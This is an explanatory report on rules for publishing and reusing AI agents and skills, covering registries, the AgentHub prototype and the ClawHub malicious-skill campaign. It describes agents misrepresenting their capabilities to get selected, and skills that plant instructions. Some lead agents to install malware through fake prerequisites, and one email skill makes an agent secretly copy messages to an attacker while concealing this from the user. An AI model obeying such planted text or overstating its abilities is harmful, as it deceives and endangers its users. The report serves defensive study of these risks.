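# Governance and security rules for publishing and reusing AI agents at machine scale

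## What it means to publish and reuse an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending payments, through tools connected to it. Developers share agents and their components through registries, which are services where publishers list them and people or programs find and download them. Programmers have shared code this way for years through the public registries npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. The problems of those registries, such as stolen accounts, look-alike names and harmful updates, also apply to agents. But software now does much of the publishing and choosing, so safeguards that depend on a person reading a page before installing may no longer work. The governance question is which rules should replace that check and who should apply them.

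### What registries carry

Some registries list whole agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for exchanging tasks between agents from different makers. Under A2A, each agent's operator posts a machine-readable card at a fixed address on its own website, listing what the agent can do and how to log in to it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a company directory in which administrators set access policies for their agents. In both cases, the listed agent is usually a running service that others call without downloading a copy.

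Public registries today carry mostly components. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows with its user's permissions. The official format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file with a name, a description and the instructions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from late 2024. "Plugin" has no settled meaning. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *@skills* that a plugin in the coding agent Claude Code is a bundle that can hold skills and MCP servers, while in Cursor, a rival product, plugins and skills are separate categories.

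*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that nine load skills and eight support MCP. Yin and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes a coding agent, counted 56,804 skills across 1,133 GitHub repositories in July 2026. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) has a higher count of 98,380 from six months earlier, but that number combines the listings of two registries, and registries overlap. *The MCP Registry*, a guide by the vendor StackOne, put the official registry at just over 23,700 MCP servers in August 2026.

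The same rules apply to components as to whole agents because a component can do nearly as much damage. A skill's scripts run with the user's permissions, and an MCP server may hold the tool that transfers money. An attacker who takes over a widely used skill therefore gains much of what they would gain by taking over the agent itself. For both components and agents, a registry has to check the name, publisher, content and change history.

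### The life of an entry

To publish an MCP server that supplies weather forecasts, for example, a developer uploads the code to npm and writes a manifest, a machine-readable file that describes what the server is, where its code is and how to start it. According to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, the developer also puts the server's registry name in the npm package to prove control of both the name and the package, then logs in and runs a single command. The official MCP Registry stores only the manifest, and the code stays on npm.

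A person used to do all of that. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found traces of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A single trace, such as a commit crediting a coding agent, was enough for a server to count, so the figure measures help with the writing, not unattended publishing. Hermes, an agent described in *Harness Engineering*, goes further and writes and patches its own skills in the background, based on finished tasks. Google's Gemini CLI drafts similar patches but puts them in an inbox for human review.

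The next step is search, in which the application that runs the agent queries a marketplace. Marketplaces copy the official registry's records, perhaps once an hour. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) lists what an engineer traditionally decided at this stage: whether the project needs outside code at all, which package, which version, and whether something already installed would do. An agent now makes these decisions in the middle of a task. It has little to go on when choosing a skill, because the model matches the user's request against a short description. Skill authors have adapted, and Yin and colleagues found descriptions padded with instructions about when to trigger the skill, including roughly 150 words of them in the main skill from the payments company Stripe.

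Installing an npm package can immediately run scripts included in it. In the official registry, a publisher cannot alter a published manifest and must submit a new version, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation, but a client that always requests the latest version will take the new one without anyone deciding to update. Publishers cannot withdraw an entry on their own. The registry's maintainers set its status to "deleted", and the record remains readable under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy. Copies already on people's machines stay there unless a client acts on the change. In the past, a careful user would have read the release notes before updating and the warning after a withdrawal.

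### How much agents install

The most direct count of the packages agents install comes from Bloom Security, a security vendor that studied millions of agents in dozens of organisations. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article, reports Bloom's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical endpoint (a laptop or other machine on a company's network) and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The figure of 70 is consistent with Bloom's other data, in which a single agent installed 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day and the average endpoint ran three agents, giving 27 to 108 packages a month. The developer figure is harder to reproduce. The article gives two to three direct installations a day on those machines, or 60 to 90 a month, which reaches 350 only if the rate applies to each of the five or more agents such a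 machine can run. These figures exclude the further packages that each package brings in.

In independent research, Stein tracked monthly downloads of MCP servers from npm and PyPI, which rose from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The data cover 3,854 of the study's 19,388 servers. They include repeated installations on fresh virtual machines and do not show whether an agent ever used the tool, so the growth is more informative than the totals.

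*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are code changes that agents proposed to software projects. It found that only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning an outside package that the project needs. Singla and colleagues used the same underlying collection and counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent-written pull requests. About 24,000 of those changes (45%) were additions, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's study. The teams covered different sets of programming languages and wrote their own rules for spotting a change, but the gap is wide enough to treat both numbers as rough.

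Neither study contradicts Bloom, since a pull request records what ends up in a project, not what the agent fetched to run a test or try an idea. But both give some reason to doubt that agents install packages recklessly. In Singla and colleagues' data, human-written pull requests contained nearly ten dependency changes each and agent-written ones fewer than two, though the tasks were not matched. Agents did more often pick a version with an already published vulnerability (2.46% of cases, against 1.64% for humans), and for 87% of those choices a fixed version was available at the time. Both studies use pull requests collected by late 2025, and coding agents have changed a good deal since.

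### Four rules and their limits

A registry with controlled names reserves part of each entry's name, the namespace, for one publisher. In the official MCP Registry, only the GitHub account "alice" can publish under io.github.alice, and only an owner of the organisation "acme" can publish under io.github.acme. Ordinary members of the organisation cannot, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to authentication. This keeps a stranger from publishing as acme, but the stranger could still open an account called acme-tools, and an agent searching for "acme" could pick either publisher's entry.

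Verified identity concerns who controls the publishing account. A company that wants to publish under com.example can add a code to its domain's public DNS record, which only someone who runs the domain can do. In the skill format, by contrast, "author" is an optional line of free text where anybody can type any name. But a DNS record proves little beyond control of the domain. A fraudster can buy a domain, and a thief who steals the right account passes the same check as its owner.

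Content integrity means that the file a client receives is the same one somebody reviewed. The usual way to check this is with a digest, a short value computed from the file. If a publisher changes even one comma in a skill, the digest changes, and a client that has pinned the skill to the reviewed version's digest will reject the new file. Specifying a version is a weaker safeguard. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, but that count includes open-ended ranges such as "anything below 2.0".

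Digests have two gaps. A harmful file has a valid digest too, and where an entry points to a service running on someone else's computer, the operator can replace the program behind the address without changing the entry. Yin and colleagues object to pinning skills at all, because "frozen text against a moving service offers only the appearance of safety." They have a point about instructions that go stale when the service they describe changes. But pinning also prevents anyone from rewriting the instructions without a new review, and the risk of staleness doesn't weaken that reason for pinning.

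A digital signature identifies who signed a piece of software and shows that it has not changed since, but people tend to read too much into it. npm offers provenance, which is signed evidence of who built a package, from which source and by which process. npm's *Generating provenance statements* states that this "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". It gives developers a reliable link to the source, which they can then inspect. An attacker who writes harmful code in a public repository and builds it there still gets a genuine signature, because the signature proves only where the code came from and not what its author intended.

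The last rule is publisher accountability, which means that a person or organisation answers for each entry and the registry can act against them. If a user discovers that the weather server copies passwords, the process that Model Context Protocol (2025) announced for its registry has the user file a report and the maintainers block the entry. A registry that held publishers accountable would also contact the publisher, check their other entries and close the account if necessary. These steps all come after the harm, and they deter less where publishers have little to lose. In a sample of 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) counted 2,392 publishers, and the median publisher had a single listing. A publisher with one listing loses almost nothing when their account is closed if they can open another for free.

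### Defaults, options and advice

A rule is enforced by default when the registry or the client applies it to every publisher or consumer unless someone deliberately turns it off. An optional rule applies only to those who ask for it, and an advisory rule is a recommendation that others may ignore. In an illustrative check of one project in npm's manual, all 1,267 packages carry the registry's own signature, but only 74 carry provenance, which publishers have had to request unless they release through npm's newer trusted publishing. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that at least 99% of the skills it measured met the format's basic mandatory requirements, such as a valid description, while optional fields like the licence or the list of permitted tools appeared in only 3 to 16%. Part of that gap is harmless, because most skills do not need one particular optional field, according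 to the specification. The format also requires a skill's name to match its folder, but only about 91% of the skills that people wrote for their own use complied. This requirement is not enforced by default, because authors choose whether to run the format's validation tool.

Withdrawal illustrates the difference between advisory and enforced rules. Model Context Protocol's guidance is advisory: it recommends that marketplaces keep each entry's status current and notes that they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry of whole agents on Amazon's cloud that leaves draft and deprecated agents out of search results, which makes the rule "operationally enforced rather than advisory". However, a program that saved an agent's address earlier doesn't need to search for it. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, argue that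 enforcement by default becomes a requirement once publishers and consumers are no longer only human.

Registries also differ in whether they are open or curated. Anyone can list an entry in an open registry, such as npm or PyPI, after light checks. In a curated registry, somebody reviews each entry first, as Apple does for its App Store and the maintainers of CRAN do for packages in the statistical language R. An open registry can still enforce strict rules. For example, the official MCP Registry accepts entries from anyone but requires publishers to prove they control the namespace they use. It leaves security scanning to the underlying package registries and the marketplaces built on top of it.

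Curation takes reviewers' time and delays or excludes some legitimate publishers. It also covers only the files that the reviewer controls. *Context Matters* (2026) found that GitHub hosts most skills and that marketplaces mainly help people find them, so a marketplace can approve a skill's listing without controlling the repository that holds the skill.

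## AgentHub: a design that builds the rules into the registry

AgentHub is a prototype registry for whole agents. By default, it applies several rules that other registries leave to publishers and users. Pautsch and colleagues, most of them at Loyola University Chicago and Purdue University, published the design in October 2025 and presented it in a five-minute talk at a workshop of ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. They argue that existing projects, such as the official MCP Registry and the Agent Name Service, a proposed directory of agents, mostly cover naming, distribution or the format of descriptions. They want to add a layer that lets programs compare agents and keeps programs from picking up withdrawn ones.

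The paper sets six requirements for such a registry: discovery, security, governance, interoperability, a visible life cycle, and clear capabilities backed by evidence. The team ran an experiment only on discovery. The rest of the paper consists of argument, a working prototype, and a plan for testing it.

### The argument for enforcement by default

The argument starts from three conditions: agents can publish agents, agents can select agents, and reuse happens automatically at scale. If all three hold, rules that are written in documentation and depend on human judgement will often not be applied. The registry should therefore express its rules in a form that software can check, and enforce them by default. Some steps of this argument are much better supported than others.

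The claim that agents publish agents has the least evidence. Neither Stein's count of AI-assisted MCP servers nor the skills that the Hermes agent writes for itself shows how often a program publishes to a public registry without human supervision. The AgentHub team doesn't have that number either, but plans to measure the ratio of automated to human publishing after deployment. Their worry that automated publishers will flood a registry with spam and grab desirable names is based on older registries, where people already do both. The analogy is reasonable, since automation makes both easier, but it has not yet been confirmed for agents.

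*We Have All the Cards* (2026) provides direct evidence that agents select other agents. It traces how this works under A2A, a protocol in which each agent has a machine-readable card. The client agent fetches the candidates' cards, puts their free text into its language model's context, and uses it to decide which agent to call. A person will treat a phrase like "the most accurate invoice reader available" as advertising. A model might too, but the card is also part of the input it uses to work out its next action, so the text can carry instructions as well as claims.

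Even if every publisher were honest, documentation would be a poor guide, because a careful publisher and a careless one can post identical entries. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that MCP tool descriptions and A2A cards explain how to call a tool or agent but have no field for how often its answers are correct, what evidence supports that claim, or when anyone last checked it.

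Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *AgentSearchBench*, using 9,759 real agents from sources such as OpenAI's GPT store and Google's cloud marketplace. They ran candidate agents on 2,952 specific tasks and had a language model grade the results. Of the first five agents that the best search method returned, about 38% counted as able to do the task. When the request was a general goal instead, the best figure was 23%. This is direct evidence that matching a request against descriptions often finds agents that can't do the job.

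The conclusion that "human judgement no longer suffices" rests partly on arithmetic. If Bloom Security is even roughly right that a developer's machine installs close to 350 packages a month, nobody is reading every package's page. But this shows only that software has to apply the rules, and a client could do that as well as a registry. Software is better than people at dull checks, and a client can compare every digest and look up every status if its maker programmed it to.

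The case for putting the rules in the registry is that one registry serves many clients, and some client makers won't bother to enforce the rules themselves. The evidence comes from older registries. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with AgentHub, compared signing habits on four services. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures and had near-perfect signing rates. On PyPI, signing declined after the registry stopped emphasising it. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing at either registry.

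More recent data show a similar pattern. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signing keys on 99% of sampled Maven packages. On npm and PyPI, where provenance is optional, only 43% and 40% of sampled packages had any release with it. The samples lean towards packages that release often, so the shares among all packages may differ.

Requiring signatures does not guarantee their quality, though. Schorlemmer and colleagues judged only 68.5% of Maven's signatures sound; others failed for reasons such as expired or missing keys. Docker Hub, which did not require signatures but supplied a dedicated signing tool, had no faulty ones. If an agent registry makes a field mandatory, publishers will probably fill it in, but some will probably do it badly unless the registry also supplies the tools.

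Strict automatic rules also block legitimate software. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional setting in pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, that refuses any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. The setting stopped 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages from installing. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand for an older line of releases, caused 14 of those failures. The rule could have caught an attack on only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware, because the rest had no earlier evidence to compare against. It did flag 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence of their own.

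A developer who runs into such a block can look up the reason and grant an exception, but an agent in the middle of a task may have no one to ask and may choose a different package. Default enforcement for agents therefore needs a defined process for exceptions, and the argument from scale doesn't establish who should grant them.

Pautsch and colleagues also raise an objection to their whole project. A sufficiently capable model might do all the planning and coordination internally and have little use for a registry of specialised agents. They reply that very general models will probably stay expensive and slow for many jobs, so a capable planner will hand work to cheaper specialists that run close to the data. The need for component registries depends less on this forecast about costs, since even a very capable model needs a tool server to reach a company's payment system.

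### From publication to revocation

The prototype has four parts: a manifest, evidence records, a log of states, and a resolver, the function that turns an agent's name into a specific version to use. To see how they fit together, suppose a company called Acme wants to publish version 1.0 of an agent that reads invoices.

Acme submits a manifest that describes what the agent can do, which permissions it needs and what it depends on. The registry checks the manifest against a fixed schema, and publication fails if a required field is missing. The registry stores each accepted manifest under its digest, so any change to the permissions creates a new manifest.

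Acme next attaches evidence, for example a benchmark run in which the agent extracted the correct total from 940 of 1,000 invoices. The evidence record links to the underlying results and applies only to version 1.0. When Acme releases version 1.1 with a cheaper language model, the old score doesn't carry over. In an ordinary registry, a publisher can leave the same performance claim in the description no matter how many times the agent is rewritten.

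The registry also opens a log for the agent, where events can be added but not removed. The design has five states: active, deprecated, rotated, retired and revoked. Each change of state has a time and a reason. Version 1.0 starts as active. A purchasing agent at another company can search for an invoice reader, find this one, resolve its name and start sending it invoices.

Three weeks later, Acme discovers that version 1.0 sends copies of invoices to an unknown address. Acme records a revocation, and from then on the resolver refuses to return version 1.0, so the purchasing agent doesn't have to read or understand a warning. The earlier "active" entry stays in the log, so investigators can establish when other companies could have retrieved the faulty version.

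The Amazon-based registry in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* hides withdrawn agents from search. AgentHub goes further by also refusing programs that request a withdrawn agent by name. But it cannot stop a program that saved the service's address and no longer consults the registry. Similarly, a copy of the registry that last updated before the revocation still shows version 1.0 as active. The team lists both outdated copies and clients that ignore an agent's state among the things to test.

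AgentHub has two further security gaps. First, the prototype as described did not yet verify signatures, though this was planned. A digest shows that Acme's manifest has not changed, but it can't show that Acme wrote it or who recorded the revocation. Second, if Acme runs the agent as a service and replaces the model behind its address, the score of 940 out of 1,000 stays attached to version 1.0 even though the system it describes no longer exists.

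Other designs address this second gap by letting evidence expire. Mittal proposes that each claim carry a date after which callers discount or recheck it, and that any change to the underlying model cancel earlier evidence. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* describes a scheduled job that looks for outdated evaluations and starts new ones, along with continuous scoring of a sample of live requests. If the scores fall below a threshold, the registry demotes the agent. Either approach would fit AgentHub's records, but would require paying for evaluations for as long as the agent stays listed.

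### The discovery experiment

The experiment tested whether a registry could pick the right agent for a request. The team used eight live agents with overlapping abilities and 24 deliberately ambiguous queries. They chose the correct agent for each query in advance, based on what each agent was meant to do.

They compared three ways of searching the entries. Keyword search looks for shared words, semantic search looks for similar meaning, and hybrid search combines the two. A fourth method added interviews, in which the system questioned the candidate agents and a language model judged their answers before making a recommendation.

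| Method | Correct agent ranked first | Correct agent in top three | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 75.00% | 91.67% | 0.01 seconds |
| Semantic search | 66.67% | 100.00% | 0.85 seconds |
| Hybrid search | 83.33% | 95.83% | 0.57 seconds |
| Hybrid search with interviews | 73.61% | 98.61% | 101.30 seconds |

The interviews made the first choice less accurate and took about 178 times as long. They raised the share of queries with the correct agent in the top three, but semantic search alone reached 100% in under a second. The team presents interviews mainly as a way to produce evidence rather than to improve the ranking. Interviews could serve that purpose, but the experiment did not test whether the evidence they produced was any good.

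With 24 queries, the differences are also small in absolute terms. Hybrid search got 20 right, keyword search got 18, and the interview figure, an average over repeated runs, is between 17 and 18. On its own, a score of 20 out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 93%. According to the abstract, structured entries and evidence improve on keyword search, but for first choices the difference is two queries.

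The number of agents is a bigger limitation, because a result from eight agents is a poor guide to how search will perform in a registry with thousands. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, a study from Amazon (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026), measured the same kind of two-stage search on registries of different sizes. On one benchmark with eight agents, the system chose correctly every time. On a separate collection of tools, its first-choice accuracy fell from 81% with 10 entries to 39% with 7,278. When a small language model instead chose from the whole list, accuracy dropped from 85% to 12%.

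The Amazon study also suggests that interviews would help less as a registry grows. In its large registries, about 70% of the errors happened because the correct entry never reached the shortlist, and an interview can only reorder the candidates already on it. With eight agents, the correct one almost always reaches the shortlist, so this limit hardly matters.

Better-structured entries may help more, depending on how bad the existing ones are. Sorathiya and colleagues had a language model rewrite sparse entries into fuller profiles. The rewriting raised first-choice accuracy by 25.6 percentage points for entries that had only a name, but made almost no difference across the full public tool collection, whose descriptions were already detailed. AgentHub's mandatory manifest would probably help most in a registry full of one-line descriptions.

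A larger test gives modest support for using behavioural evidence. Wu and colleagues sent short trial tasks to candidate agents and used the responses to rerank them for 100 general requests. For three of the four ranking models, the quality of the top five results improved by between 0.4% and 1.6%. For the fourth, based on GPT-5.2, it fell by 2.7%, although the ranking of the top ten improved slightly. The researchers call the gains substantial, which overstates changes of this size. Adding developers' usage examples to the searchable text also improved results for most of the search methods, and a registry can do that without running any agents.

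### Agents that overstate their abilities

During the experiment, Pautsch and colleagues noticed that agents misrepresented their capabilities in ways that helped them get selected. They report this as a weakness of their pipeline but do not say how often it happened. The weakness is especially serious for interviews, which rely on the agent's description of itself. An agent that falsely claims it can reconcile multi-currency invoices may be chosen over one that accurately describes its limits.

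Mittal notes that language models judge their own competence poorly, so an agent may claim an ability it lacks without anyone intending to deceive. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing groups of agents inside companies, lists the misrouting of tasks and the gaming of capability signals as separate risks. Closing an account might deter a publisher who inflates claims to win business, but it won't make a model better at judging its own abilities. Tests with known answers can catch both deliberate and unintended overstatement.

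Mittal explains why the problem would persist in an open market, using the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they pay an average price, sellers of good cars leave, and average quality falls further. In an agent registry, a publisher who pays for careful testing looks the same as one who merely claims to have tested, and so gets no return on the expense. The proposed remedy is to make honest description the better strategy by ensuring that the combined cost of getting through tests and of being caught later (*c*) is greater than what an agent gains by overclaiming once (*g*). This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured either quantity in a real registry.

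AgentHub's evidence records would raise *c* only if someone other than the publisher could check them. A benchmark score that Acme reports about itself is still an unverified claim. The team intends evidence to be signed and re-runnable, so that users could repeat Acme's test and compare the results. They could detect an invented score this way, but not a publisher who ran ten benchmarks and reported only the best one, so it also matters who chooses the test.

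### Unfinished tests and the cost to openness

The paper proposes security and governance experiments but reports no results from them. The researchers would attack the registry with look-alike names, false identities, manifests that request excessive permissions, malicious updates and hidden instructions. They would then compare how many attacks succeed under different rules, such as mandatory signatures or verified namespaces, and how long detection and containment take. They would also add agents with exaggerated claims about their abilities to test whether requiring evidence exposes them. These experiments would test the paper's central claim that enforcing rules by default makes automated reuse safer.

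The roadmap scheduled the first stable schemas and signature checks for January to March 2026, tests of revocation across mirrors for April and May, the attack suite for June to August, and a journal article for September. No results from the later stages appear to be public as of early December 2026. Support for AgentHub's rules therefore still comes from the design's reasoning and the record of older registries.

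Pautsch and colleagues worry that such rules could reduce openness. They want publishing to stay easy and namespaces transparent, but an open registry without safeguards invites spam and squatting, in which someone registers a valuable name to sell it or mislead people. Strong safeguards also carry risks, since the registry can remove entries without explanation or end up serving the vendor that runs it. The researchers want security signals that software can act on "without turning governance into opaque central control".

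They cite a 2016 naming dispute on npm. npm transferred the package name "kik" from an independent developer to a company of the same name. The developer protested by withdrawing all his packages, including left-pad, which had 11 lines of code. Thousands of projects that depended on left-pad, directly or indirectly, could no longer be built. Both the registry's power over names and a publisher's power to withdraw code harmed people who had no part in the dispute.

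Default enforcement makes such disputes more serious. Where withdrawal is advisory, a marketplace or client can ignore a takedown it considers unjust. In AgentHub, one revocation makes the resolver refuse an agent to everyone who requests it. This protects Acme's customers when an agent leaks invoices, but it would also serve a vendor that wanted to remove a competitor. The log helps by preserving the time and stated reason, but the reason can still be a bad one, so the design needs an appeal process at least as much as it needs the log.

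The governance plan would measure some of this, including rejection rates by reason, the typical time to settle a dispute, how often checks block legitimate submissions, and how much control a few publishers gain over the namespaces. The team would also simulate spam campaigns, naming disputes and emergency revocations.

For the longer term, the AgentHub paper suggests a federation, in which several organisations run connected registries under auditable procedures so that no single operator decides everything. A federation weakens vendor control but makes revocation slower and less certain, because each member has to receive the revocation and act on it. Blockchain registries decentralise control further. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines one such standard, ERC-8004, which keeps separate public records of agents' identities, their clients' feedback and independent checks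 of their work. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A publisher could therefore build a good record and sell the identity, and a client that relied on past feedback would be trusting the wrong party.

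## ClawHub: an open marketplace with few checks on publishers

Real attackers have not yet tested AgentHub's rules. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, received hundreds of malicious uploads within weeks of becoming popular, when it had almost no rules for publishers.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can manage its user's email and calendar, edit files and run commands. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was earlier called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the forum Hacker News. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* reports that OpenClaw had over 100,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of developers' interest, that month and over 250,000 by March. OpenClaw has since become a non-profit with a full-time team.

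In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, an incident analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, confirms that this was the only restriction and attributes the attacks that followed to the open upload policy. ClawHub's developers intended the waiting period to slow abuse without keeping out legitimate contributors. But an account's age reveals little about its owner, and an attacker could create several accounts and wait a week, or use existing ones.

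### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, when one account released a fake trading bot for Polymarket, a betting site. Three more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

The security company Koi made the attacks public on 1 February and named the campaign ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that had regularly installed new skills from the marketplace. The agent and a human researcher audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and the researcher validated each finding. They judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign because the tactics were nearly identical.

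The attackers wrote long, professional documentation for each of those skills, describing an ordinary use such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Under prerequisites, they claimed that the skill needed a helper program from another website. The program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. ClawHub hosted only the text that directed users to it. On Windows, the attackers also protected the download with a password so that antivirus programs could not scan its contents.

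Koi and Antiy describe people following these instructions, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents doing so. The trick can work on people who use AI tools because they are used to installing extra components, and on agents because they treat a skill's documentation as instructions for their task.

An advisory on 3 February announced the manual removal of the skills, but the clean-up was incomplete. Two days later, *Technical Report*, a study from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), listed eight confirmed malicious skills that were still available. Antiy found another 60 packages from a single account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total.

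### Why the counts differ

Several security companies counted malicious skills in early February, and their totals range from 76 to 1,184, mostly because they counted different things. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* gives a percentage instead.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
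| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills, including removed ones | 76, after manual checks |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in the upload history | 1,184 |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | The skills it analysed | About 17% |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 (under 8%) |

Koi's first count covers the marketplace at one moment, whereas Antiy searched the upload history, which includes skills ClawHub had already removed. Antiy's timeline accounts for about 390 malicious skills up to 31 January. The other 800 or so packages are either skills that attackers uploaded in the next few days or new versions of skills already counted, and Antiy does not separate the two.

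Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill once, however many versions it had, and only after checking it by hand. Their automatic detectors found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), but the team did not have time to review them all, so the figure of 76 is a minimum. Some of the 534 may be careless work by honest authors.

Bitdefender's 17% is the hardest to reconcile because the article gives no total. It may be higher than Koi's share because attackers were uploading hundreds of skills that week, but it may also depend on which skills Bitdefender chose to analyse.

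All four companies sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers. Koi's first figure is the easiest to check, because the company published the name of every skill it counted. According to that figure, about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious at the start of February. By mid-February Koi's total had more than doubled, but the share had fallen because the marketplace had grown almost fourfold.

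None of these counts measures how many people lost data or money. Download counts are a poor substitute because publishers can inflate them, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn.

### A few accounts and one dominant trick

A few accounts uploaded most of the malicious skills. Antiy attributes the 1,184 malicious packages it identified to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 (90%). Bitdefender separately linked 199 skills to one of those two.

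An academic study, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), found a similar concentration. It collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills from 50 accounts, and two of those accounts had published 569 of them (81%). The team started with skills named in public reports, searched for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the repository's history. Two researchers reviewed every skill, which makes the labels reliable. But the search favoured prolific attackers who had already been caught. It could easily have missed someone who published a single harmful skill and escaped notice, so the 81% probably overstates the concentration.

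The skills were also repetitive, with 607 of the 703 (86.3%) relying on a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. Only 12 tried to take control of the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its stated purpose or making it run the attacker's code at the start of every later session. Guo and colleagues note that these attacks have no equivalent in older package registries. Such attacks may be more common than the sample suggests, since many of the original reports came from companies looking for conventional malware.

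*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports a stricter measurement, but of other registries. Its 98,380 skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills on GitHub. Pattern searches and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The team ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and monitored it for up to a minute, looking for stolen data and undisclosed connections. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that triggered an alert and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection.

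One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), using the same template to impersonate 85 different brands. Some of the other skills relied on instructions alone. An email skill, for example, directed the agent to secretly copy every message to the attacker and never mention this in conversation.

The 0.16% is compatible with Koi's 12% because the sites were different, ClawHub was in the middle of a mass upload, and the academic team counted a skill only if it misbehaved during the test. When the researchers re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93% contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test. The true rate could therefore be much higher, but the researchers did not establish how many of those triggers were harmful.

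*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a later figure that also looks low, with 206 malicious verdicts among 67,453 skills on 31 May, or 0.3%. But an AI reviewer issued nearly all of these verdicts without human confirmation, and moderators had already spent months removing harmful skills.

### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub first let users report skills, then added several layers of scanning. The dates below come from Antiy, Unit 42, and OpenClaw's announcements.

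| Date in 2026 | Change | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 February | Signed-in users can report a skill | No, but three reports hide the skill automatically |
| February | VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, checks every skill on publication and daily afterwards | Yes; a malicious result blocks downloads, a suspicious one adds a warning |
| By 1 June | ClawScan, an AI reviewer, gives each new version a verdict before it enters the catalogue | Yes |
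| 1 June | SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner, looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions | The scan is, but its findings alone block nothing |
| 1 June | Each skill has a Skill Card stating its publisher, origin and abilities | ClawHub supplies the card; users need not read it |
| Proposed | Signatures on skills | Not in force at the start of June |

The reporting feature depends on someone noticing a problem, and three dishonest accounts could use it to hide a competitor's skill. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can take action against the accounts of people who abuse reports, and moderators can restore a listing after a false alarm. Publishers who lose access to their accounts can also appeal, a step that AgentHub's design lacks.

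Scanning gives every user some protection without any effort on their part. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal partnership, it acknowledged that instructions in ordinary language that lead an agent to do harm will not match a virus signature. The initial scan also ran after publication, so a new skill could be online before its result arrived. The June process scans skills before publication. It combines several scanners, which rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills with any warning had been flagged by only one of three scanners.

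ClawHub has made less progress on verifying publishers. ClawHub itself checks the information on a Skill Card, so a publisher can't just type in a well-known company's name. But the card identifies an account, so a fraudster who opens a new account would also get an accurate card.

Plugins have a stronger naming rule. OpenClaw accepts a package called @acme/invoices only from the acme account, although this doesn't prove that the account belongs to the company Acme. If the company complains, staff can consider evidence such as domain ownership or control of the same name on npm, according to OpenClaw's *Namespace Claims*. Publishers need this evidence only in a dispute, and none of the announced changes requires every publisher to prove who they are.

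### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and described five harmful skills that were still available. Unit 42's parent company now sells Koi's security product, so this work is not fully independent of the original ClawHavoc report. The five skills are selected cases, so they do not show how many harmful skills remained.

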